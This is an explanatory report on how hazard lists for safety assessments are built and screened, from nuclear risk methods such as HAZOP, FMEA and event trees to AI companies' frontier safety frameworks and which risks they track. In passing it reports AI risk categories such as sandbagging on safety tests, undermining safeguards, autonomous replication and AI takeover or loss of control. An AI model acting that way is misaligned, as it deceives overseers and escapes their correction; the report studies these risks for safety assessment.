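# Completeness of AI hazard lists and the effect of screening rules

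## How hazard lists and event trees are built, and where hazards drop out

A hazard list is a list of hazards or risks that people use to decide what a safety assessment will examine. Nuclear and chemical engineers have worked from such lists for decades, and AI companies now write their own. Several publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which severe risks the company tests for and what it does when a system crosses a threshold. A team does not test for a hazard that is missing from its list, so the rules for what goes on the list also limit what the team can find.

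### Hazards, risks and initiating events

A hazard is a condition, property or behaviour that can cause harm if something triggers it. Risk combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a parachute jump as an example in its 2013 glossary of risk terms. The skydiver's height above the ground is a hazard. Her risk is the chance that both her main and reserve parachutes fail, combined with what happens to her if they do. The jump is the initiating event, the first disturbance in an accident sequence. A risk taxonomy is a hazard list arranged into categories and subcategories. For skydiving, the categories might include equipment, weather and human mistakes.

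In a power plant the initiating event is less obvious. The NRC classifies earthquakes as a hazard and a shock of a particular strength as a "hazard event". After a shock of 0.1 g, a tenth of the acceleration of gravity, the initiating event is typically a manual shutdown. At 0.3 g or 0.5 g, analysts typically assume that the plant loses grid power. One entry on a hazard list can therefore cover several accident sequences that each need their own analysis.

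In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf applies the distinction between hazard and risk to AI. Her example of a hazard is a language model that generates text with biases that disproportionately harm or benefit different groups. The corresponding risk has a severity, which she rates "critical" because the text could lead to injuries to several people, and a likelihood, which she puts for illustration between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10.

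Standards bodies define risk differently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares two international standards. ISO 31000, written for organisations in general, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. The choice affects what gets onto a list, because a company that follows the general definition can enter a late product launch beside an injury to a member of the public, and will then have to divide its attention between them.

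### Four procedures that produce entries

Engineers mostly build hazard lists using set procedures rather than from memory, and each procedure makes some hazards easy to find and others hard.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured group review of a design. The current guide to the method is the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). In the version that the University of Idaho teaches, the team picks one component, notes what its designers intend it to do, and picks a process parameter such as flow. The team then combines the parameter with each of seven guide words (more, less, none, reverse, as well as, part of, other than). For a coolant pipe, the resulting deviations include high flow, low flow, no flow, backward flow, and coolant mixed with something else. For each deviation, the team looks for causes and consequences,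 judges whether the existing protection is adequate, and suggests a remedy if it is not. The team repeats this for every parameter and component, so a plant with 50 components and four parameters for each would have 1,400 combinations to consider.

Primatech, a consultancy, claims that guide words can generate any conceivable deviation from design intent, provided that the team has defined the intent fully. If the team leaves a function out of that definition, the guide words cannot generate deviations from it. Primatech also observes that practitioners have little trouble applying "no", "more" and "less" to flow and pressure, which produces the obvious entries. Even a complete list of deviations would leave out harm from a system that meets its specification, which Khlaaf insists safety engineering must also cover. For example, no guide word leads directly to the hazard of a pump delivering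 exactly the intended amount of solvent into a badly ventilated room, because the pump is working as intended.

A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from parts and their functions. The classic written procedure is the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), which engineers still use although the department withdrew it in 1998. The analyst defines the system, draws block diagrams of how its parts depend on one another, and goes through the items one at a time. For each output the analyst considers at least these typical failure conditions:

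- it operates too early
- it fails to operate when it should
- it operates intermittently
- it fails to stop when it should
- it loses its output during operation
- its output degrades
- it fails in some other way peculiar to the system

A reserve parachute could open inside the aircraft, fail to open, or open only partly. The analyst records the effect of each failure on the item, on the next level up and on the whole system, and notes how an operator would detect it. The analyst also assigns each failure a severity category based on its worst potential consequence. Category I means death or the loss of the weapon system, and Category IV means no more than unscheduled repair.

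FMEA's limits are written into its procedure. The analyst treats each failure as the only one in the system, except when the failure would go undetected or the part has a back-up. The standard does not apply to software. It covers failures "within specified ground rules", which the contractor writes. However, the final report must list every item the analyst omitted and give a reason for each omission.

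Khlaaf argues that FMEA suits AI poorly. Hardware parts fail at random and at rates that engineers can measure, whereas software failures come from the design and persist until someone changes it. Analyzing parts separately also misses failures that emerge from the system as a whole. Even in nuclear work, according to the NRC, analysts generally use FMEA only to find initiating events for new designs that have no operating history. NASA relied on it more broadly. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the agency turned away from calculating the probability of mission success after an early estimate came out unacceptably low, and it relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

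NASA then took up an alternative that included fault trees. To build one, the analyst assumes that the system has failed in a particular way and works backward to the combinations of causes that could have produced the failure. The Hasso Plattner Institute's *Dependable Systems Course* (2013) compares this to Sherlock Holmes reconstructing a crime from the evidence. *System Reliability Theory* (Rausand, 2005) traces the method to 1962, when Bell Telephone Laboratories used it on the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. The analyst defines the system, its boundary conditions and the accident to be explained, called the "top event", then draws the tree and extracts the minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of causes that is enough to bring about the top event, but only if all of them occur.

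The NRC's parachute example includes a fault tree for the reserve chute, which fails if it tangles or does not deploy. The tree lists a broken rip cord and a failed automatic activation device as causes of non-deployment, and a dead battery and a faulty alternator as causes of the device's failure. If the cord and the device can each open the chute alone, and the device needs both the battery and the alternator, there are three minimal cut sets: a tangled chute; a broken cord with a dead battery; and a broken cord with a faulty alternator. The tree covers its top event quite thoroughly but contains nothing about any other accident, because the analyst chose the accident before drawing the first branch. The NRC glossary also cites a definition under which analysts extend each branch to the point where failure-rate data exist, which makes it unclear how to treat a cause that nobody has measured.

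To build an event tree, an analyst takes an initiating event and follows it forward through the success or failure of each safeguard. In the NRC's example, the initiating event is a skydiver's jump. If the main chute opens, or if it fails and the reserve opens, she floats to the ground. If both fail, she dies. The tree leaves out an aircraft crash on the way up because it begins with the jump, and a skydiver who floats down into a lake counts as a success. These gaps don't matter in a teaching diagram, but somebody also chooses the starting point and defines the outcomes of every working event tree. Accumulative harm, which builds up from many small effects rather than a single event, fits the format badly because it has no obvious first event.

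Researchers have tried all four procedures on AI. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) list adaptations of FMEA and HAZOP, as well as fault trees and event trees for a scenario in which a superintelligent system takes control. They consider both kinds of tree too simple on their own for catastrophic AI risks, which involve interacting technical, economic and political factors as well as failed components.

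### A worked event tree

Nuclear analysts combine event trees and fault trees in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which estimates how often accidents will happen and how bad they will be. The event tree shows the possible sequences of events, and the fault trees show how each safeguard in those sequences can fail.

Suppose a disturbance occurs at a plant 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. If staff detect it, they should be able to correct it, but detection fails 1 time in 10. An independent automatic shutdown should then stop the plant, but it fails 1 time in 100. An accident happens only if both fail. The analyst finds the frequency of each path by multiplying the disturbance's frequency by the probabilities along that path.

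| Path after the initiating event | Calculation | Frequency per year | End state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection works | 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.09 | Safe |
| Detection fails, shutdown works | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.0099 | Safe |
| Detection fails, shutdown fails | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.0001 | Accident |

The accident frequency is 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years. More initiating events would mean more trees, and the analyst would add up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in an accident. The NRC defines core damage frequency, the main result of a reactor assessment, as a sum of this kind.

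The analyst might have overlooked an initiating event that occurs once in 1,000 years and has no safeguard to stop it from causing an accident. The true total would then be 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011 accidents a year, or about one every 909 years. This rate is eleven times the estimate, even though every number in the table is correct.

The better a plant's safeguards against the listed events, the more the accuracy of its risk estimate depends on the list being complete. If engineers make the shutdown ten times as reliable, their estimate falls to one accident in 100,000 years. The true total falls by only about 8 per cent, from 0.0011 to 0.00101 accidents a year, so it goes from 11 times the estimate to 101 times.

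The overlooked event is also a hundred times rarer than the one in the table. Even if a colleague had proposed it, a rule excluding initiating events rarer than once in 100 years would have removed it. Frequency is a poor guide to an event's importance unless the analyst also checks which safeguards could keep the event from leading to an accident.

Omissions inside the tree can cause errors just as large. Multiplying the two safeguards' failure probabilities, 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If both depend on a power supply that is dead 1 time in 100, the accident frequency is about 0.0011 a year, again eleven times the estimate, even though the analyst has identified the right initiating event.

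### Three ways a hazard goes missing

An overlooked event could be missing from a hazard analysis because nobody thought of it, because a screening rule removed it, or because the analysts merged it into a category that hides it. An auditor needs a different approach to find each kind of gap.

A hazard that nobody thought of is not in the documents, so an auditor can read the whole file without noticing that it is missing. Finding it takes something from outside the file, such as another team, another method or an accident. HAZOP's "other than" and FMEA's catch-all condition are meant to prompt analysts to think further, but what analysts write in response depends on what they can imagine.

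A screening rule is a criterion for removing a hazard from further analysis, such as a minimum frequency, severity or measurability. EPRI's *Terms and Definitions*, a glossary from the research institute of the US electric power industry, describes the screening of external hazards as eliminating those that pose no credible risk to a site, judged by their frequency, their intensity and the characteristics of the plant. A screened-out hazard is therefore one that somebody considered and then removed. If the team kept the kind of record the Department of Defense asks for, an auditor can reopen the decision. The auditor should assess the removed hazards both individually and as a group. A hundred hazards that each cause an accident once in a million years are negligible individually, but together they cause one every 10,000 years, which would double the original estimate in the worked example.

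Merging is harder to notice, because the list appears to cover the hazard. The NRC wrote its glossary partly because of the term "internal events". Some analysts include fires and floods inside the plant, others exclude them, and some use the term without defining it. "Internal" once meant inside a piece of equipment and later came to mean inside the plant. By convention, loss of grid power still counts as an internal event unless another external event causes it. "Human error" can mislead in a similar way. The NRC's definition excludes malevolent behaviour, but a manager who sees the term on a list might well assume that it includes sabotage by an employee.

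AI taxonomies differ enough for the same thing to happen. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) compares four of them. One divides systemic risks into 13 categories, with separate entries for warfare, irreversible change and harms to non-humans. Another, from the OECD, has five broad headings, including accountability and "robustness, security and safety". A team using the OECD's headings could place warfare under security or human rights, or could check off all five without considering warfare. Users of the longer taxonomy are less likely to assume that a hazard has been examined just because a heading covers it, though the longer taxonomy is not necessarily better.

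### Why lists need screening, and what completeness can mean

No team could analyze every combination of failures in a complex machine, so some screening is necessary. Applying the seven typical failure conditions to each part of a machine with 1,000 parts gives 7,000 single failures, which a patient team can work through. But the same machine has about 24.5 million pairs of failures and tens of billions of triples. Analysts exclude nearly all of these combinations by treating each failure as the only one.

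General-purpose AI raises the same difficulty, but with uses instead of parts. Khlaaf points out that these models have so many possible applications, and therefore risks, that nobody can assess them all unless the developer first defines the conditions of use.

The NRC's glossary was also screened. Its authors began with more than 1,000 terms and reduced them in eight steps. They dropped terms with well-established meanings that were unlikely to cause confusion, except those fundamental to understanding risk, such as "probability". They moved some terms that their rules had marked for removal to a separate glossary, because those terms mattered for one particular hazard. Koessler and Schuett also screened their list of assessment methods. They excluded techniques that engineers had developed for hardware reliability, but added that these might become more relevant later. In both cases the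 authors published their rules, so readers can see which ones they disagree with.

A hazard list can be complete only relative to a stated scope, because anyone can extend a list by widening its boundary or dividing its categories more finely. The scope covers at least the system, the conditions in which people will use it, and the kinds of harm that count. Ziosi and colleagues describe risk management as a sequence in which an organisation settles scope and criteria before it identifies any risks. Others may therefore have made the largest exclusions before a team starts looking for hazards.

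In the nuclear industry, the NRC defines a "full-scope PRA" as one that includes internal and external hazards, all power levels and shutdown, and every stage from core damage to public health effects. But it generally covers only the reactor and its associated systems, and includes the spent fuel pool only if analysts choose to assess the whole site. An assessment can therefore meet the definition without estimating what happens if the pool loses its water.

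Khlaaf proposes borrowing the "operational design domain" from automated driving for use in AI. This is a description of the specific conditions in which a system should behave properly, and it gives assessors something to check a hazard list against. It also lets developers make a list easier to complete by defining the domain narrowly, since a narrow enough domain has few hazards, whatever users go on to do with the product. A reviewer therefore has to check both that the list covers the stated scope and that the scope fits how people will really use the system.

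People who write about AI risk draw four conclusions about hazard lists. Some want short lists with strict entry criteria, so that developers focus on dangers they can measure and act on. Others would widen the criteria because they believe strict ones exclude whole classes of harm. Engineers who use system-theoretic analysis would derive hazards from the structure of the system and its controls instead of collecting them one by one. Still others hold that every list is incomplete, and that developers and regulators should plan for completeness uncertainty, the uncertainty about a risk estimate that comes from what the analysis leaves out.

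## The case for a short list with strict entry criteria

AI companies that keep their hazard lists short argue that a developer can hold back a dangerous system only if it has decided in advance what to test for and which result should make it do so. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) sets out their reasoning. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

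The Forum doesn't claim that these lists cover every hazard that matters. It notes that many developers have ordinary risk policies for a broad range of problems. A frontier safety framework adds scrutiny for the few risks so severe that a developer might have to pause a system's development or release. The Forum compares this with nuclear energy, finance and national security, where organisations separate the risks they can manage routinely from those that need exceptional precautions.

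### The Forum's four features

According to the Forum, frameworks are especially valuable for risks that share four features:

- Heightened marginal risk: the AI system adds to the danger, and is not just an alternative to existing tools such as search engines. For example, it might let people with little skill build chemical weapons that only well-resourced states could build before.
- Severity and scale: the harm could be severe for many people, or cost tens of billions of dollars.
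- Credibility: there is a credible pathway to extreme harm, even if the harm is unlikely.
- Velocity and irreversibility: the harm could be instantaneous or impossible to reverse, so the developer may have too little warning to react.

Under the credibility feature, the Forum would keep an unlikely catastrophe if someone can explain how AI could cause it. By contrast, a frequency cut-off of the kind engineers use, such as a rule against events rarer than once in 100 years, would remove many catastrophes. AI developers could hardly apply such a cut-off, because they have no long record of component failures from which to calculate frequencies. They therefore have to judge credibility themselves, and the Forum acknowledges that they have limited evidence for this.

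### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) had turned similar ideas into entry rules two months before the Forum's report. A capability becomes a Tracked Category only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria, four of which closely match the Forum's features. OpenAI then measures the capability for each covered release and prepares safeguards for when a system crosses a threshold.

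| Criterion | OpenAI's definition, paraphrased | Nearest feature in the Forum's report |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | It is possible to identify a causal pathway to severe harm that frontier AI enables | Credibility |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for the harm | None |
| Severe | A plausible threat model in the area would create severe harm | Severity and scale |
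| Net new | Nobody could cause the outcome at that scale, with those actors or at that cost, using existing tools (such as those of 2021) without frontier AI | Heightened marginal risk |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists | Velocity and irreversibility |

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, and how. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The economic figure is about ten times the Forum's, so a cyberattack that cost $50 billion and injured nobody would be severe by the Forum's standard but not by OpenAI's. It would also count as catastrophic in the UK's National Risk Register, which according to the Forum sets the threshold at tens of billions of pounds or more than 1,000 deaths.

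The "net new" criterion uses a fixed baseline of 2021, which makes it stricter on developers. If OpenAI instead compared each system with whatever was already on the market, every release might seem to add only a little danger. The Forum calls the gradual increase in danger that would result "risk creep". A fixed baseline avoids this, but it also means OpenAI counts some dangers as new long after other companies' systems have made them common.

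OpenAI states in a footnote that Meta's framework, published in February (Meta, 2025), partly informed its criteria. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, describes six catastrophic outcomes in two domains, cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. One outcome is a fully automated break-in to a large corporate network that follows best security practice. OpenAI drew on Meta's work and both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so the three groups did not develop their criteria independently, and the similarity of those criteria is only weak evidence that they are right.

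### How OpenAI sorted its categories

The first version of the framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), had four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats. In 2025 OpenAI split two of these, removed one, and created Research Categories for capabilities that fail the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm.

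| Capability | In 2023 | In 2025 | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Part of CBRN | Tracked | Could make weapons easier to create and use |
| Cybersecurity | Separate category | Tracked | Could allow cyberattacks on a larger scale |
| AI self-improvement | Part of model autonomy | Tracked | Could speed up AI progress in ways that are hard to follow and perhaps impossible to remedy |
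| Long-range autonomy | Part of model autonomy | Research | Threat model is not mature enough |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Part of model autonomy | Research | Threat model is not mature enough |
| Nuclear and radiological | Part of CBRN | Research | Nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting |
| Sandbagging (underperforming on safety tests) | Not listed | Research | Could make test results invalid |
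| Undermining safeguards | Deception only, under persuasion | Research | Could defeat the protections against tracked risks |
| Persuasion | Separate category | Removed | Does not fit the criteria, and needs solutions at the level of society |

OpenAI gives the classified information involved and physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, as its reasons for demoting nuclear weapons, not a lack of severity. The secrecy affects whether OpenAI can measure the risk, and the barriers affect how plausible it is that an AI system would make the difference. But OpenAI doesn't say which of the five criteria the category fails, so a reader can't tell what would have to change for OpenAI to restore it.

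Research Categories have some influence on releases. If a system reaches a dangerous level in any Tracked Category, OpenAI may also use the long-range autonomy category to require a report on safeguards against misalignment, meaning harm that the system causes on its own rather than at a user's request. If a system might be sandbagging, OpenAI may assume that its true ability is at the high end of what the tests allow. Both responses depend on the Tracked Categories, so even very advanced long-range autonomy would not trigger the report on its own.

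The removal of persuasion is harder to explain. In 2023 OpenAI had defined four levels of it, from the persuasiveness of a low-quality article up to the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which it called "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". In 2025 it wrote that the framework is for risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm and that persuasion risks do not fit the criteria. The reference to the definition suggests that persuasion failed on severity. A weapon for controlling nation-states could presumably harm thousands of people, so OpenAI must have come to doubt either the scenario or that the harm would be of the right kind. The framework includes no analysis of either question.

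The beta's persuasion category included tests for social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information) and deception. In 2025 OpenAI moved social engineering to long-range autonomy and deception to undermining safeguards. It entirely removed only the influence of AI systems on the beliefs of large numbers of people.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports a defense of the removal of persuasion by an AI safety researcher who has no ties to OpenAI and asked to remain anonymous. He considered it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through terms of service, because the risk is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a chemical attack. Persuasion can also do good. The article mentions research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. OpenAI's own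 "high" level, persuasiveness equal to that of a "country-wide change agent", would also be difficult to test because it concerns influence over a whole country.

Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework five months after OpenAI removed persuasion. Google also belongs to the Forum, so companies that endorse much the same criteria disagreed about whether a closely related hazard meets them. The most likely reason is that companies apply the criteria to a threat model rather than to a topic, so the outcome depends on which scenario a team writes down first. A team will probably judge the harm too diffuse if it imagines a wave of misleading campaign posts, but it may judge the harm severe if it imagines a system talking officials into a disastrous decision.

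### The search for unlisted categories

Entry criteria can only screen hazards that somebody has proposed, so a developer with a short list also needs a way to find new candidates. OpenAI (2023) described its list as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and made the search for "unknown unknowns" one of the framework's five main elements. It asked its Preparedness team to watch for new categories of risk and make the case for adding them. The team was to include this work in a monthly report to company leaders, the board and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews safety decisions. Madry, who led the team, repeated the commitment in a statement that appears on a US Senate website.

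OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* describes a public contest in which the company offered $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best descriptions of unusual but plausible misuse. It received hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages and graded them on technical rigour, uniqueness, scale of damage and clarity. The winning ideas included causing a financial crisis in a strategically important country, interfering with patients' medical doses, and disrupting flight paths by radio. About 70 per cent of entrants emphasised persuasion, the one category that OpenAI later removed. OpenAI's own search had therefore not suggested that persuasion was a minor concern. This doesn't prove that the removal was a mistake, since contestants may have written about the danger most familiar to them, and popularity is not one of the five criteria for inclusion.

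The 2025 framework omits this procedure. OpenAI still commits to a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on its own research and outside experts, to periodic reviews of both kinds of category, and to a full review of the framework at least once a year. These steps could turn up a new hazard, but the framework no longer gives any team the specific task of looking for unlisted ones, and it drops the monthly report. OpenAI's twelve-entry list of changes mentions giving less priority to safety drills but not removing the search for unknown categories. OpenAI no longer promises to carry out that search, though it may well continue it internally.

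The Forum reports that some developers look for emerging risks, such as by studying how people use released systems or consulting experts in fields outside the current list. It recommends using its four features to decide whether a newly discovered risk belongs in the framework. Developers can therefore find a new hazard and still leave the list unchanged.

### The companies' lists compared

OpenAI's 2025 framework was still in use in the autumn of 2026. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on legal compliance in May, it called the framework the "foundation" of its approach. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was on the way, but the posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November do not include one.

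Meta has replaced the framework that influenced OpenAI with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which is now in its second version and covers three areas. For Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the table gives the Forum's June 2025 statement that every member's framework includes at least two of three common domains. The table also includes Google DeepMind's later addition.

| Company | Hazards on the list | Date or version |
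|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | April 2025, with five further Research Categories |
| Meta | Chemical and biological; cybersecurity; loss of control | Version 2 |
| Google DeepMind | At least two of CBRN, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour; harmful manipulation | June 2025; manipulation added September 2025 |
| Anthropic | At least two of CBRN, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour | June 2025 |

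OpenAI and Meta agree on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, where there are past attacks to learn from, but they differ on what a system might do by itself. Meta added loss of control to its original list and assigns it a risk level, as it does for chemistry and biology and for cybersecurity. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta could not rule out that its model reached the "high risk" threshold in either of those two areas before safeguards, but it rated loss of control "moderate or lower". OpenAI keeps its nearest equivalents, autonomous replication and undermining safeguards, among its Research Categories.

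The Forum's use of "CBRN" shows how a merged category can hide a gap. The Forum lists CBRN as a domain on which developers are approaching consensus, but OpenAI had removed radiological and nuclear risks from its Tracked Categories two months earlier. A reader of the Forum's list could reasonably but wrongly conclude that OpenAI has a threshold for nuclear weapons.

### Why developers want the list short

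The developers' best argument is that a power to halt work needs a trigger that people can check. The Forum describes an "if-then" structure with two kinds of threshold. An enabling capability threshold marks the point at which a system could make extreme harm possible without further safeguards. An acceptable deployment or training threshold is used to judge whether the safeguards are good enough to release the system or continue training it. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before release for a system that reaches its High capability level, and also during development for one that reaches Critical. In biology, a system reaches High if it enables people with only basic technical training to create a known biological or chemical threat. In cybersecurity, the Critical level includes a system that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human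 help.

OpenAI has since applied that last threshold. In September 2026, *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity and that it required stronger safeguards. Those safeguards would have been much harder to insist on if the framework had referred only to "harm to society", because a company under commercial pressure can always argue that a vague condition has not yet been met. Still, a measurable trigger doesn't make the decision automatic, since the Safety Advisory Group weighs test results together with other evidence and OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendation.

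Attention is also limited. OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and the Forum makes the same point about resources. Each Tracked Category requires a threat model, thresholds, automated tests and sometimes laboratory studies. OpenAI's biological tests alone cover five stages of creating a threat, from the initial idea to release. A company with three categories and ten releases a year covered by its framework would have to complete 30 assessments. With the taxonomy of 13 systemic risk categories that Irigoyen and colleagues examined, it would have to complete 130, and might do many of them badly. Safeguards also cost money. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

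This argument depends on the listed hazards accounting for most of the danger. In the worked event tree, making the shutdown system ten times as reliable reduced the true accident rate by only about 8 per cent, because most of the accidents came from an event missing from the list. Finding out whether AI developers are in a similar position would take evidence beyond OpenAI's criteria, because those criteria determine what OpenAI measures.

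In 2023 OpenAI answered this worry by describing its categories as the minimal set of "tripwires" needed for any catastrophic scenario it could reasonably envision. Such a list names capabilities that many harms have in common instead of the harms themselves. OpenAI noted, for instance, that a system needs autonomy before it can copy itself out of the company's control, improve itself or acquire resources, so a single test for autonomy gives warning of all three. A short list can therefore protect against a much longer list of harms, as long as every catastrophic scenario requires at least one of the listed capabilities. But removing a category is also riskier, because each one may cover many harms. When OpenAI dropped persuasion, it lost the warning for any scenario in which mass persuasion was the only tripwire.

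Developers also argue that general-purpose AI has so many uses that a team could go on imagining disasters indefinitely, and the Forum warns developers against "becoming overly speculative". OpenAI's contest supports this argument, because one call for ideas brought in hundreds of entries. Someone had to decide which ones deserved further work, and published criteria are a fairer way to do that than the reviewers' personal preferences. This is a good reason to screen hazards, but it doesn't settle how strict the screening should be, or whether a hazard that nobody can yet measure should count as speculation.

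### What other policies require for excluded hazards

Developers also say they don't ignore the hazards they screen out. The Forum refers to wider risk management policies, and OpenAI writes that its other safety work covers many harms below the severity threshold. If these other measures were as strong as the framework, it would hardly matter which list a hazard was on.

Nuclear risk has the stronger backup measures. OpenAI has no capability threshold for it, but builds safeguards to stop its models from helping with high-risk questions about weapons and tests how well the models refuse. It also promises more research on the threat and lists stronger safeguards, in consultation with the US government, as a possible response.

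OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) names three alternatives for handling persuasion: the Model Spec, which publicly describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave; limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying; and investigations of misuse. OpenAI also studies how persuasive its models are and supports technical standards and laws on the origin of online content. These measures are in use, and in October 2026, for example, the company's safety page carried a post on disrupting "false front" operations that used AI.

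But most of these measures work differently from a threshold. Investigators look for misuse after release, so some of the harm may happen before they find it. Limits on campaigning apply to customers who break the rules, and do little about a model that changes its users' opinions in ordinary conversation. The Model Spec does cover the model's own behaviour, but it describes how OpenAI aims for models to behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that when OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026, it acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version. Goldman and Kahn report that OpenAI would stop assessing models for persuasion risk before release, and OpenAI's account of the alternatives gives no level of persuasive ability at which it would hold a model back.

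Meta makes a similar distinction but publishes more about hazards outside its framework. The abstract of its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* separates the evidence on catastrophic risks that informed the launch decision from "additional considerations", which include content safety and the model's general behaviour. Outsiders can therefore see some results for hazards that have no threshold in the framework.

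Under its 2023 rules, OpenAI could not have kept developing a model whose persuasion risk remained critical after safeguards, except to make it safer. The 2025 framework removed persuasion from the list, so OpenAI could continue developing such a model unless it first put persuasion back.

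## The case that entry criteria exclude whole classes of harm

A rule that removes persuasion from a list may also remove every other hazard of the same kind. Each of OpenAI's criteria is poorly suited to some kinds of harm, and so is its decision to list only capabilities. Most of the researchers who describe these harms were not writing about OpenAI's framework, and several wrote before it existed, so applying their arguments to it takes some interpretation.

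### Harm that builds up slowly

OpenAI requires a harm to be instantaneous or irremediable. Accumulative harm does not easily meet this criterion because it arrives slowly and seems fixable for a long time.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. In the "decisive" version, a superintelligent system pursues some goal, such as making paperclips, and abruptly destroys humanity in the process. In the "accumulative" version, many smaller disruptions weaken the economy, politics and public trust until a further event causes an irreversible collapse.

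She illustrates the second version with a scenario set in 2040. Fake media has ruined public debate, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments are too distrusted and too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

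A developer with a cybersecurity threshold might prevent that attack, as OpenAI's "tripwires" are meant to do. But Kasirzadeh thinks a "modest perturbation" could be enough once society is fragile, so the final trigger could be a model well below the threshold or something unrelated to AI. An event tree that began with the blackout would leave out the earlier damage that made recovery impossible.

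*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. In the US, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI does most of the work, people lose their main source of spending power. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits have less reason to look after their citizens, as already happens in some states funded by oil. Companies can use their growing wealth to push for laws and attitudes that favour more automation. People might gradually lose all influence over these systems, and even the ability to meet their basic needs. This could happen without an attack, without a sudden jump in capabilities, and without any AI system seeking power or disobeying its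 instructions.

Whether OpenAI's criterion excludes this process depends on when assessors apply it. A firm that replaces its accountants with AI can hire them back, so the harm can be remedied at first. Kulveit and colleagues call the end state "effectively irreversible", which would make it irremediable. A harm of this kind can qualify under OpenAI's rules, as AI self-improvement did, but assessors would have to consider the whole process, and they normally look at one release at a time.

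It is also unclear whether people would let either scenario happen. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both rely only on feedback that makes matters worse and show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is a little unfair, because both accounts include resistance. Kasirzadeh describes citizens who resist surveillance, but their governments respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues consider a state that shares out AI wealth to protect its citizens, and reply that the citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. But both accounts assume that resistance fails and don't show that it must, so an assessor could reasonably call the middle steps of each scenario unproven.

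Jedlička's alternative is that the mere expectation of extremely advanced AI could cause major social upheaval. Testing a model could not give warning of this, because the harm might come before the model exists.

### Behaviour that nobody can test for yet

The "measurable" criterion suits capabilities (what a system can do) better than dispositions (what it tends to do). A capability test can show that a model can write a working cyberattack, but not whether it would launch one unprompted. Sandbagging, which is deliberately underperforming on safety tests, is especially hard to measure because a model that does it could also underperform on a test for sandbagging.

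Some dispositions may appear only when AI systems interact. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that competition between AI agents, systems that act with some independence, could produce undesirable dispositions. They also point out that developers build and test today's systems in isolation. A team could test one model thoroughly and still not see how it behaves among rivals.

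A hazard may also be measurable, but not by the developer that keeps the list. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking disempowerment through AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the proportion of popular content that people still create. Statisticians could try to collect these figures, but a developer couldn't get any of them by testing a model before release.

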